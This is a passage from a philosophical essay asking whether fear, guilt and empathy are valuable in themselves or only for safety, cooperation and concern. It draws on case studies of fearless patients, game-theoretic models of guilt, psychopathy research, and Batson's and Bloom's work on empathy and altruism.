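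At 70, Cameron scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on one for depression. She told the researchers that she never panics and did not panic even in a recent road accident. *The Woman without Pain (2020)*, a blog post about Ariel Levy's profile of her in *The New Yorker*, quotes her saying that she is "never worried about anything". The post also cautions that some of this may be due to her personality and not to her mutations.

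Cameron's condition has harmed her, but mostly through the lack of pain. She has often burned herself, noticing only when she smelled her own flesh, and her hip joint wore out without hurting. She also forgets words mid-sentence. Yet NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, which quotes the same profile, reports that she did not realise she was different from anyone else until she was 65. She could tell when people were hurt or upset, and when something bad happens she immediately looks for a way to make it better.

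If fear were an important part of a good life in its own right, one might expect a life with almost no anxiety to seem more obviously incomplete. But the evidence is thin. The questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, nobody has measured how deeply she loves people, and a person may not notice the lack of something she has never had. She also lacks more than fear. According to a passage from the profile that patience_limited posted in *A world without pain*, she has never felt extremes of rage or grief either.

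Comparing the two women suggests that fearlessness does little harm in a safe life and great harm in a dangerous one, as we would expect if fear is useful only for safety. But their conditions differ too much for the comparison to establish this.

### Fear of death and the wish to live

Fear of death raises a special difficulty because removing it might also seem to remove the wish to stay alive. The fear is an emotion, while the belief that death is bad is a judgement, and a person can have either without the other. A man may wake at night terrified of dying although he believes that death will do him no harm, and a woman may calmly rewrite her will while still thinking that dying at forty would be a disaster for her.

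The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that the judgement was false and that the fear would go once people saw this. He argued that everything good or bad for us lies in what we experience, and death is the end of experience. Death is present only when we no longer exist, so people who dread it are suffering now over something that will not trouble them when it comes. Epicurus expected this insight to also end the longing for immortality and make mortal life more enjoyable.

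In his 1970 essay *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel replies that death is bad because of what it takes away. Someone who dies at 30 and would otherwise have had fifty more good years loses those years, even though there is nobody left to feel the loss. Nagel compares this to an intelligent adult who is left with the mind of a contented infant after a brain injury. The patient does not mind, but we still think something terrible has happened to the adult he was. Nagel also responds to the Epicurean poet Lucretius, who observed that nobody regrets the time before their birth. He argues that a person who died later would have enjoyed more life, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else.

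Epicurus and Nagel disagree about whether something can be bad for a person who never experiences it. Many people already believe it can, since they would think it bad for a man if his friends despised him behind his back, even if he never found out. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject Epicurus's argument, and would still have that reason if they no longer feared death. Nagel's account refers to the good things a person would have had and never mentions fear.

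The wish to live could survive in the same way. A mother who wants to see her son grow up has to stay alive to do it, and she would still want to see it if she did not dread dying. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued in 1973 that some desires, such as the wish to finish a book, do not depend on the assumption that we will be alive, and that these desires give us a reason to go on living.

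The two cases fit this view but hardly test it. S.M. reported very little fear on questionnaires that covered dying among other subjects, yet the attempts on her life made her angry. She may have been angry about nearly dying, or only about how people treated her. Cameron scored zero on a depression questionnaire that covers thoughts of being better off dead, so she reported no such thoughts. That alone doesn't show that she wanted to live, but she was also cheerful and optimistic.

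For some people, the wish to keep living may depend mainly on fear. Imagine a very old man who enjoys nothing, has nothing left that he wants to do, and asks for every possible treatment because the thought of dying terrifies him. Without the terror, he might refuse treatment. Anyone extrapolating his preferences should not assume that the calmer man is right, just as they should not assume this about Fred without his hatred. There is a case for listening to the old man's calmer self if he wishes he were not ruled by terror, but not if he thinks terror is the proper response to the end of everything.

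### Thrills, courage and moral inquiry

People sometimes seek fear out. They queue for roller coasters, and some visitors to the Skywalk do not want to leave. But for S.M. at least, the thrill of the haunted house did not depend on fear. She enjoyed it and reported high excitement, similar to what she feels on a roller coaster, while her fear stayed at zero.

Courage seems to need fear more directly. S.M. was not being brave when she walked first into a dark corridor, because she had no fear to overcome. Two clinical psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition found her resilient and even "heroic", but they might not have called her heroic if they had known. Aristotle said that a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be mad or insensible. He thought brave people fear the right things to the right degree.

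If courage is valuable for its own sake and fear is part of it, then nothing could replace fear, because courage without fear would not be courage. Still, people do not treat fear as valuable for this reason. Nobody gives a child a phobia of dogs so that the child can be brave on the way to school. We admire a firefighter who enters a burning house because she risks something she cares about to save someone. She could do that without feeling afraid if she fully understood the risk and wanted very much to live. Perhaps she would not be courageous in Aristotle's sense, but it is hard to say what valuable thing she would lack.

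In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), Kurth argues that anxiety is a response to uncertainty and that it can make people think harder about what they ought to do. Suppose a nurse suspects that a colleague is stealing drugs from the ward. If she reports him and is wrong, she may ruin his career, but if she says nothing, patients may suffer. The decision makes her anxious, so she checks the records again and asks an older colleague for advice. Without that anxiety, she might have acted on her first impression.

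This is a good reason for living people to keep some anxiety, but an instrumental one. If curiosity or a firm habit of checking made the nurse inquire just as carefully, she would not need the anxiety. Extrapolation is partly a substitute for it, since extrapolation is supposed to supply the facts and extra thought that anxiety would have driven her to look for. Her unease may also show that she takes the stakes seriously, and we would think less of a perfectly calm nurse, but mainly because calm people often don't care. If this nurse spent the whole night checking the records and gave up her day off to get the decision right, her calm would seem like a strength.

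### Fear for other people

The best case for keeping fear for its own sake comes from love. When a child is late home from school, her parents' fear seems to be part of caring about her, as Darwall's account of caring would suggest. Would they lose anything by taking a drug that removed the fear but left them searching the streets just as hard?

S.M. has very little fear but still acts out of concern for others, as when she goes to the frightened friend in the storm. This counts against the idea that fear is necessary for caring about people at all, but we can't tell from it whether her caring is like that of someone who would have been afraid for the friend. Cameron's lack of worry raises the same question about how she cares for her two children, and we can't answer it from any of the published measurements.

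The parents might value their fear only for two subtler uses, showing the child that she matters and keeping them searching when they are exhausted. Suppose that the drug also made them show their love in other ways and never tire. Some parents would take it without hesitation. Others would refuse, saying that they do not want to be calm while their daughter may be in danger. The drug would do everything the fear does, so their refusal doesn't come from a mistake about the fear's effects. For them, being open to this fear seems to be a terminal value, or part of one.

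These parents value the disposition to feel fear, but they would be happiest if nothing ever triggered it. They can also value it without wanting to keep its present threshold, which natural selection set regardless of how false alarms feel. They could refuse the drug and still welcome a phone message that the bus had broken down and their daughter was safe on board.

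## Is guilt more than a means of cooperation and repair?

Like fear, guilt is painful, and people would have a good reason to lose it if something else made them treat each other just as well. But guilt is easy to confuse with other unpleasant feelings. Suppose Ruth promises to drive her friend Tom to a job interview but stays in bed out of laziness, and Tom loses his chance. She feels regret if she wishes she had chosen differently, but people can also regret choices that wronged no one, such as buying the wrong sofa. She feels shame if she feels smaller in the eyes of people who know or might find out. She feels guilt if it pains her that she wronged Tom, and she may feel this just as strongly if she tells him she had a flat tyre and he believes her.

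Many psychologists also contrast guilt, which they say leads people to apologise, with shame, which they say leads people to hide or lash out. Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, argues that this contrast comes largely from one questionnaire, which described guilt through constructive responses and shame through harmful ones. Studies that used other measures found little difference between guilt and shame in how responsible people felt or in whether they thought about the act or about themselves. It is therefore safer to define guilt by what it is about than by what it makes people do.

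### What guilt might be for

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that animals can benefit from helping others who will later return the favour. A cheat gains once but may lose a valuable partner. Trivers suggested that guilt evolved to make cheats compensate their partners and behave better afterwards, which saves the relationship.

The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that moral emotions are also useful before anyone has cheated, because they work as commitments. If people can tell that Ruth would feel terrible about cheating them, they will trust her even where nobody could catch her. She then gets opportunities that a more calculating person would miss, but only if guilt is hard to fake.

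The psychologist Sznycer argues in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* that guilt corrects the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare. Ruth gave Tom's interview too little weight compared with another hour of sleep. When she learns how much it mattered to him, guilt raises that weight, making her more likely to help him next time. Shame, on this account, limits the damage when bad news about a person spreads. Guilt should therefore arise even if the other person will never find out.

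The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem objected in 2022 that many evolutionary accounts explain only the guilt people anticipate. Dread of guilt might have got Ruth out of bed, but it is less clear why she would suffer after the harm is done, especially since people prone to guilt are also more prone to depression and self-loathing. They answer that when Ruth shows her pain, the people around her share some of it through empathy, and they can relieve their own discomfort by forgiving her and taking her back.

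Kurth replies that this story fits shame at least as well. Ramsey and Deem rely on experiments in which mock jurors gave lighter sentences to remorseful defendants, but some defendants showed remorse with downcast eyes and a trembling voice, which look more like shame. Shame also probably evolved before guilt, out of the submissive behaviour that protects weaker animals from stronger ones. If empathy already led groups to take back members who were ashamed, it is unclear why selection would have produced a second painful emotion with much the same function.

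Kurth suggests that guilt is a cultural invention that helped people keep to their norms once societies grew too large for gossip and scolding to work well. Guilt has no distinctive facial expression and no clear precursor in other primates, and some small societies have no word for it. The lack of a word is weak evidence, since people can feel things they cannot name. If Kurth is right, guilt has a use but no evolutionary function, and a society that invented it might also invent a less painful way to solve the same problem.

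### A game between strangers

A simple game shows how guilt could support cooperation. Ruth and a stranger agree to post each other goods, and they will never deal again. Each can cooperate by sending the goods or defect by sending an empty box. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that Ruth suffers a guilt cost, *g*, if she betrays someone who cooperated. Her payoffs are:

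| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ruth defects | 5 − *g* | 1 |

Without guilt, Ruth does better by defecting whatever the stranger does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if the stranger cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the stranger defects. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is greater than 2, 5 − *g* is less than 3, so cooperating becomes her best reply to a cooperator. Defecting remains her best reply to a defector, since she feels no guilt about sending an empty box to someone who sent her one.

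If the stranger feels the same guilt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and Ruth's choice depends on trust. Let *q* be the probability that the stranger cooperates. Ruth should cooperate when 3*q* is greater than (5 − *g*)*q* + (1 − *q*), which simplifies to

*q* > 1 / (*g* − 1).

If guilt would subtract 3 from her payoff, she needs to think the stranger more likely than not to cooperate, but if it would subtract 6, a probability above one in five is enough.

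Suppose Ruth is replaced by Noor, who never feels guilt but keeps her promises to anyone who keeps theirs. Noor makes the same choices as Ruth, and she and the stranger receive the same goods as before. The number *g* could also stand for a fine, a habit or respect for promises. Ruth doesn't feel any guilt when things go well either, because the prospect of it is enough to make her cooperate.

Noor may still lack some of guilt's other uses. Strangers need to know that they can trust her. If Frank is right, they can partly see that Ruth is trustworthy, though a public record of kept promises might serve Noor equally well. Noor's rule also covers only promises, whereas guilt can alert people to harms that nobody foresaw when making the rules, such as a joke that humiliated a colleague. Noor also needs some way to put things right when she makes a mistake.

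### Apology after a mistake

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) presents a mathematical model of cooperation between players who sometimes make mistakes. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the main simulations, each round leads to another with probability 0.95, so an encounter lasts 20 rounds on average, and players choose the wrong action by accident 1% of the time. A player who cooperates until their partner defects, and then always defects, does well until an accident ruins a good partnership. A "guilt-prone" player follows the same rule but apologises after defecting and forgives anyone who apologises.

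Fakers can exploit guilt-prone players by apologising and then defecting again. Guilt-prone players can resist them if false apologies often fail or if apologising lowers the apologiser's payoff. This loss hurts fakers more because they incur it repeatedly, while a sincere player incurs it once and returns to a long partnership. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, a loss of 0.4 gave guilt-proneness the best chance of spreading among the values tested. At 90%, the best value was 0.2, and when faking was harder, any loss made guilt-proneness less likely to spread.

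This helps explain why guilt is painful, since people who punish themselves or make burdensome amends accept a loss that insincere people would rather avoid. But the guilt-prone players in the model don't feel anything. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that "guilt-prone" names a pattern of behaviour and that organisms can be altruistic without guilt. Noor could follow the same pattern by apologising, replacing what Tom lost and keeping her word afterwards. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) likewise models guilt that carries a penalty for artificial agents, to help engineers design cooperative systems. Such systems need agents that behave the right way, whether or not they feel anything.

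Experiments support the idea that guilt helps people repair cooperation. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au reported two studies in 2003, one with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and one in which people proposed how to divide a sum of money. Participants who felt guilty after acting selfishly cooperated more the next time than selfish participants who felt no guilt, even a week later. *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* reports that guilt also restored cooperation in a game about sharing electricity, while anger led to retaliation.

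These studies compare people who feel guilty with people who may not care. None includes anyone like Noor, who cares about the other player and makes amends without guilt. Guilt is also not an especially accurate means of repair. In experiments published by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues in 2011, guilty participants made things up to their victims at the expense of third parties rather than themselves. Someone who calmly worked out what everybody was owed might have done better.

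### People who feel little guilt

Psychopathy may seem to show what people are like without guilt. It is a group of traits that includes guiltlessness, lack of empathy, dishonesty and poor impulse control. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic patients in secure hospitals could tell moral rules from conventions. Most children can by the age of three. They say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says.

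According to *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's small sample of psychopathic patients tended to treat every violation as wrong whatever an authority said. This looks like a failure to understand what is special about harming people, which some attribute to a lack of empathy. But patients who hoped for release also had a reason to condemn everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making 109 prisoners classify each violation as either wrong whatever an authority says or wrong only because a rule forbids it. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, though some individual traits did.

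Other tests use dilemmas such as the runaway trolley. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual decisions in such dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either. "Unusual" here meant being more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, a choice many philosophers would defend. Marshall and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders judged the dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. Cima's team concluded that psychopathic offenders know right from wrong but do not care.

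That slogan may be too simple. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing other people distress, and suggests that ordinary dilemmas miss this effect because people can answer them from abstract principles. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either what they found acceptable or what society would. Psychopathy seemed to affect both their own standards and their understanding of other people's.

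People with little guilt can therefore know most of what others know about right and wrong. But we can't tell from psychopathy what guilt adds to a life, because psychopathic people usually lack concern for others as well. If a man steals from his grandmother and feels no guilt, his not caring about her may explain both the theft and the lack of guilt. Noor does care about people, so we can learn little about her by comparing her with psychopathic people.

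### Approval Reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed in 2025 that pride, the wish to follow norms and much of human conscience come from an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". He thinks of the brain as having a reward function, which is a rule for scoring states or actions. A learning agent is built to score well by this rule. In people, the function makes pain bad, and makes food good when they are hungry. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that the function also makes us feel good when someone who is paying attention to us feels good, and bad when that person feels bad. The effect is strongest with people we like or admire.

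Byrnes thinks that imagining such a person's reaction also triggers the reward, perhaps thousands of times a day. If Ruth keeps her promise, she enjoys a little of the approval her friends would feel if they knew, and this is pride. If she breaks it, she feels some of their disapproval, which would account for much of her guilt. Knowing that Tom will never find out doesn't make the feeling go away at once, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may stay anxious about the huge spider inside.

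Much of this is conjecture. The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says that nobody has worked out all the details of how it works in people. His evidence consists mainly of everyday observations, which other theories can often explain too. For example, Sznycer's account also predicts guilt over secret wrongs, but because Ruth undervalued Tom, not because of what her friends would think. The two accounts differ when everyone a person admires would approve of the harm. Sznycer can more easily explain why a soldier feels guilty about killing a prisoner even though his whole unit would praise him for it. Byrnes could reply that the soldier imagines how somebody outside the unit would react, or that he feels direct sympathy for the prisoner, which Byrnes treats as a separate drive.

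In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, because everyone he grew up with thinks this is theft. Approval Reward explains his guilt well. It also suggests a problem for extrapolation, because Byrnes believes that people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from this drive. If so, Ruth may want to keep her guilt partly because her friends admire people with a conscience. She still wouldn't see guilt as merely a means to approval, because she feels bad about what she did to Tom and wouldn't be satisfied if a pill made her friends think well of her while Tom was still out of a job.

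### A debt or a fitting response

Friedrich Nietzsche gave a much darker history in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* notes that the German word *Schuld* means both guilt and debt, and Nietzsche argued that the idea of guilt grew out of the idea of debt. In his account, a creditor whose debtor could not pay got the pleasure of hurting him instead, so people came to think that suffering could settle a debt. When people began to live in organised societies and could no longer take out their aggression on others, they turned it against themselves. Religion then made the debt unpayable by making God the creditor.

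Even if this history is true, guilt could still have value today, and Nietzsche himself warned against confusing a thing's origin with its present purpose. But the history does give us some reason to be suspicious of the feeling that guilt ought to hurt. If Ruth stays awake punishing herself long after she has done everything she can for Tom, her suffering doesn't compensate him.

The philosopher Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, gives a different explanation of why the pain matters. He defines guilt as the unpleasant experience of appreciating that one seems to be to blame for a wrong. Guilt is fitting when the person really is to blame, just as fear is fitting when something is dangerous. Portmore thinks that wrongdoers also owe guilt to their victims, whereas nobody owes it to a terrorist to fear him. He argues that wrongdoers owe their victims proper regard and a full appreciation of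 what they did, and that they cannot provide either without feeling guilty.

Portmore supports this by comparing belief with appreciation. Someone can learn from a friend that a painting is magnificent, but they do not fully appreciate it until its beauty moves them. Similarly, a wrongdoer could accept that they were to blame and remain unmoved. Portmore also borrows an example from Gideon Rosen, in which a wrongdoer sincerely and cheerfully promises to do better, without remorse. Most victims would find this unsatisfying even if they believed the promise.

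To show that wrongdoers deserve guilt, Portmore imagines two drivers who each kill a pedestrian when their brakes fail. Blane knew that his brakes were faulty and was too lazy to fix them. Inocencia's brakes had a flaw that nobody could have found. If only one driver will feel guilty, and the guilt will change nothing else, it seems more just for that driver to be Blane.

This is plausible, but someone deciding whether to keep guilt needs to compare a world where Blane feels guilty with one where nobody does. Portmore argues that people usually focus on that comparison, and that this is a mistake when the question is what Blane deserves. He allows that the pain might be bad enough to outweigh the good of Blane appreciating what he did. Dana Nelkin imagines wrongdoers who feel no guilt but wish they had acted differently and work hard to change, and she thinks their world is better because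 it contains less suffering. On Portmore's view, that world would still lack something of value, but he does not claim that it would be worse overall.

### Inocencia's feelings

Inocencia also poses a problem for the view that guilt is fitting only for wrongdoers. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander would not, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Other people will try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too quickly.

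Philosophers disagree about whether agent-regret is a kind of guilt. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* argues that it is, against the standard view that guilt includes the thought of having done wrong. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, also accepts that people can feel real guilt without believing they are guilty. Portmore would say that such a feeling either misrepresents what happened or is an emotion other than guilt. Whichever view is right, most people would think it strange if Inocencia felt only what a witness feels.

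Agent-regret is hard to explain as a means of preventing wrongdoing, since the driver did nothing wrong. It may still be useful, because it could make careful drivers more careful or lead Inocencia to visit the family and offer help. Its absence may also be a sign that a driver doesn't care whether the child lived. But suppose that Inocencia has given up driving, helps the family as much as they want, and is clearly heartbroken about the death. Many people would still expect her to feel regret for her own part in it. They seem to see this regret as a way of taking the death seriously, whether or not it does any good.

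### Does valuing people require guilt?

These considerations suggest the stronger claim that someone who could never feel guilty would not fully value other people. If this follows from what it means to value someone, Noor does not fully value others, however well she behaves. But if it is only usually true of human beings, she may be an exception.

Suppose that Noor, like Ruth, once stays in bed and makes Tom miss his interview. She tells him the truth before he asks, finds him another opening, thinks for days about how she came to do it, and never does it again. She is sad that he was hurt, but it pains her no more than if a stranger had hurt him.

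Portmore would say that Noor does not fully appreciate her wrong. His examples do show that a bare belief is not enough, but Noor also attends to Tom, understands her own part, and is strongly moved to make amends. The painting example shows only that full appreciation may require emotion, not that the emotion must hurt, since awe at a painting is usually pleasant. If Noor did feel pain at her own part, she would already count as feeling guilt by Portmore's definition. The argument for a conceptual link therefore seems to establish that people who value others must respond in a special way to their own wrongs, but not that the response must be painful. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* cites Gilbert Harman for the related view that serious guilt feelings are not an essential part of morality.

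Real people who don't feel guilt often don't care about others either, which may be why Noor seems colder than her behaviour suggests. Guilt and concern could go together very reliably in humans without guilt being part of what it means to value someone.

Tom might still prefer Ruth as a friend. If he wants her pain as a penalty, his wish depends on the retributive ideas that Wiegman questions. If he wants it as proof that she cares, Noor's actions could in time provide the same proof. But he may want friends who would feel pain if they wronged him, and want to be that kind of friend himself, even if guilt never made anyone more reliable. In that case he values the capacity for guilt for its own sake, as part of friendship, much as some parents value being able to fear for their child.

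A person can value this capacity without wanting all the guilt people now feel. Tom would not want Ruth to sink into self-loathing over one missed interview. Portmore thinks that once a victim has forgiven a wrongdoer, the wrongdoer may let the guilt go, even if it would still be fitting.

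## Is empathy valuable apart from the concern it produces?

People who praise empathy often have three things in mind. One is sharing a feeling, as when you become miserable because your friend is. Another is understanding what somebody feels. The third is concern, which means caring about another's welfare for that person's sake, whether or not you share their feelings. Noor, who makes amends without feeling guilty, has plenty of concern. If concern is what people really value in empathy, an extrapolation could drop the shared feeling without losing anything they value in it.

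People can share someone's feelings, understand them, or care about the person without doing all three. The psychologist Bloom (2014), in *Against Empathy*, uses "empathy" for sharing feelings and calls understanding them "cognitive empathy". Successful con men and torturers are good at understanding other people but do not care about them. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares its distress without understanding what is wrong. A mother can comfort a child who is scared of thunder without being scared herself. This is one of Bloom's favourite examples, according to The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain*, a review of his 2016 book.

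Empathy may not even involve sharing another person's feelings. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that when someone hits their thumb with a hammer, you imagine their pain, more or less vividly, but do not feel pain in your own thumb. They define empathy as this imagining and distinguish it from emotional contagion, in which one person's sadness makes another person sad.

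### Trading places with Elaine

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help for the other person's sake. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) hypothesize that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person in need. By empathic emotion, Batson means sympathy, compassion, tenderness and similar feelings. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that the helper need not feel the same emotion as the other person, only something negative when things are going badly for that person. Batson's "empathy" is therefore much closer to concern than to shared feeling.

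People often do not know or will not say why they helped, so asking them is a poor test. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes a better one, which is to change the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach some selfish goal. If people still help, that goal was not their ultimate one.

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine on a screen. She seemed to be receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear, though she was really acting. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students had agreed to watch only two of the ten trials, so they could refuse and leave. The others would have to go on watching. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either similar to her own or different, because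 people tend to feel more concern for those who resemble them. These percentages of students offered to trade places:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

We would expect someone who helps only to end their own discomfort to leave if they can. Most students left when Elaine seemed different from them, but when she seemed similar, nearly all of them offered to take the shocks even though they were free to go.

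Each group had only 11 students, and a student who expected to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving might have helped to avoid that, or to avoid guilt or disapproval. Later experiments tested these explanations and several others one at a time, and the results generally supported Batson's hypothesis. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) object to testing explanations separately because a selfish motive absent from one experiment may be active in another.

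Cialdini and colleagues also offer a rival explanation. When people feel close to someone or take their point of view, they begin to see part of themselves in that person, a feeling the researchers call oneness. Helping that person is then partly a way of helping oneself. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. The students chose how much help they would give, from none, through an apartment guide, to days of free lodging and more. They also rated their concern and their sense of oneness. Across three studies, concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account. Batson disputed this, and in a later exchange with him, *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?*, Cialdini's side argued that empathy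 alone produces superficial help at best.

These results do not show that the helpers were selfish. Feeling at one with your brother may be a consequence of caring about him, and ratings collected at the same time cannot show which came first. Cialdini and colleagues also say that people who feel at one with someone do not confuse that person's situation with their own. A woman who offers her brother a bed knows that he is the one without a home, and she wants him to have somewhere to sleep. If a sense of oneness led her to want this, it explains her concern, but the concern is still for him.

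Oneness also doesn't easily explain a finding Batson describes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). People felt more concern for a child, a dog or a puppy in need than for a student much like themselves, even though a college student presumably has more in common with another student than with a puppy. Batson takes the result as a sign that concern grew out of parental care.

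### A place on the waiting list

Concern for one person can lead people to treat others unfairly. In a 1995 study by Batson and colleagues, participants read about Sheri Summers, a child with a painful terminal illness. A treatment would make her more comfortable, but other children were ahead of her on the waiting list, many of whom had waited longer or needed it more. The researchers told some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. The American Scholar reports that three-quarters of the first group moved her up the list, compared with one-third of the second.

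In a companion experiment, participants assigned pleasant and unpleasant tasks to other people. Those who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral. They were acting against their own standards, so an extrapolation based on those standards would have grounds to correct the favouritism, and would not have to remove their concern for the person they favoured.

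Bloom uses the Sheri case in a larger argument against sharing feelings. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out people who are nearby, attractive or like us, and leaves everyone else in the dark. It cannot take account of numbers, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people separately. It can lead to cruelty, since people who feel a victim's pain may want revenge, and it exhausts people who care for the sick. Bloom also thinks we can do without it. In Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), a talk about his book, he points out that people condemn littering and tax evasion even though they cannot name anyone who suffers from them. He recommends compassion guided by reason instead.

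His use of the Sheri case has a serious flaw, however. The participants who moved her up the list had imagined her feelings, which on Batson's theory produces sympathy and compassion. Nobody showed that they shared her pain. The case is therefore at least as much evidence against compassion as against shared feeling. Persson and Savulescu likewise argue that compassion, like empathy, is biased towards people close to us and insensitive to numbers. The American Scholar raises the same problem with Bloom's discussion of the gifts that poured into Newtown, Connecticut, after a school shooting. He attributes them to empathy because he thinks they were excessive, but the donors may have felt concern without sharing anyone's grief, or may have wanted to impress their neighbours.

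### One child or eight

Bloom also relied on the identified victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people known only as a number. Isegoria's *The Case Against Empathy* (2013) quotes a passage in which he cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people would flood the post office with money for one little girl's operation but hardly notice a rise in preventable deaths at underfunded hospitals. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov seemed to confirm this in 2005. They told participants that an expensive drug could save either one sick child or eight, and showed some participants names, ages and photographs. Participants offered the most for a single identified child.

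A close replication in 2024, with 1,835 Americans, did not find this effect. Participants imagined having earned five dollars and said how much of it they would donate. They offered no more for an identified child than for an unidentified one, and no more for one child than for eight. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) had reported a similar effect in *Sympathy and callousness*. They also reported that careful thought made people less generous to identified victims without making them more generous to unidentified ones. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a replication of that study also failed.

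A review of 22 earlier experiments had already found only a very weak effect, with a correlation of 0.05. When other researchers corrected that figure for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell almost to zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that the statistical method they used can pull real effects toward zero, so the effect may exist in some settings. But it is too uncertain to support much of Bloom's argument.

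His complaint about numbers is better supported. The 2024 participants no longer preferred one child to eight, but they did not offer more for a drug that would save eight children than for one that would save a single child. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody knowingly treated eight lives as worth no more than one. The result also doesn't show whether shared feeling was the cause, since concern that was insensitive to numbers would produce the same offers.

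### Training people to feel

In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, Bloom (2017) claims that compassion differs from empathy both in the brain and in how it makes people behave. Much of the evidence comes from Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues, who compared two kinds of mental training in 2014. Volunteers watched short films of people in distress, practised sharing other people's suffering, and watched more films. They then practised directing warmth and goodwill toward others, and watched films again.

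Empathy training made the films more painful to watch and increased activity in brain areas that also respond to one's own pain. After compassion training, the volunteers' distress fell, their positive feelings rose, and different brain areas became more active, including some linked to reward. This suggests that people can face suffering warmly without being overwhelmed. It does not show that compassion can occur without shared feeling, because every volunteer who learned compassion had first practised empathy. The study also did not measure whether anyone helped. An earlier experiment by the same group found that compassion training increased helping in a computer game, but it compared compassion training with memory training, not empathy training.

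Persson and Savulescu accept that too much empathy can paralyse people, as when doctors become absorbed in their patients' pain. But Bloom himself quotes a Buddhist scholar who says that meditation helps people move quickly from feeling others' distress to acting with compassion. On that description, shared distress is still the first step.

Other critics think Bloom underestimates how far people can control their empathy. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, argues that people who fail to empathise with strangers are often unwilling rather than unable, perhaps because it would be painful or expensive. They make more effort when they are lonely, think their friends value empathy, or believe it is a skill they can develop. Feeling for one person can also benefit others. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, found that people who felt empathy for one woman with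 AIDS, or for one homeless man, became more positive about the whole group. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, report that organ donors show unusual empathy for people distant from them.

Bloom answers, in an interview with Book Club Babble, that even someone with perfect control over their empathy could not learn from it that a hundred thousand lives matter more than a thousand. Persson and Savulescu would use reason to compare the numbers and decide whom to help, and imagination to motivate the help. They suggest imagining the suffering of one person from a large group, and then reminding yourself that everyone else's suffering is just as real.

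This is a good defence of empathy as a tool, which is all Persson and Savulescu intend, since they say empathy "is not an end in itself". They allow that a person may need empathy to become concerned about others but not to act on that concern later. If you pull a stranger out of the path of a bus, you have no time to imagine how being hit would feel, so you act from a habit that earlier empathy may have helped to form. They think living people still need to practise empathy because old biases return. But an idealized self whose concern was already firm and fair would not need that practice.

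### Autism and insensitivity to pain

Empathy is not necessary for acquiring concern if people can be deeply concerned about others without ever having shared their feelings. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people show this is possible. She thought that autistic and psychopathic people both lack empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious and try hard to treat others well. She concluded that moral concern can come from recognising other people's interests as reasons to act.

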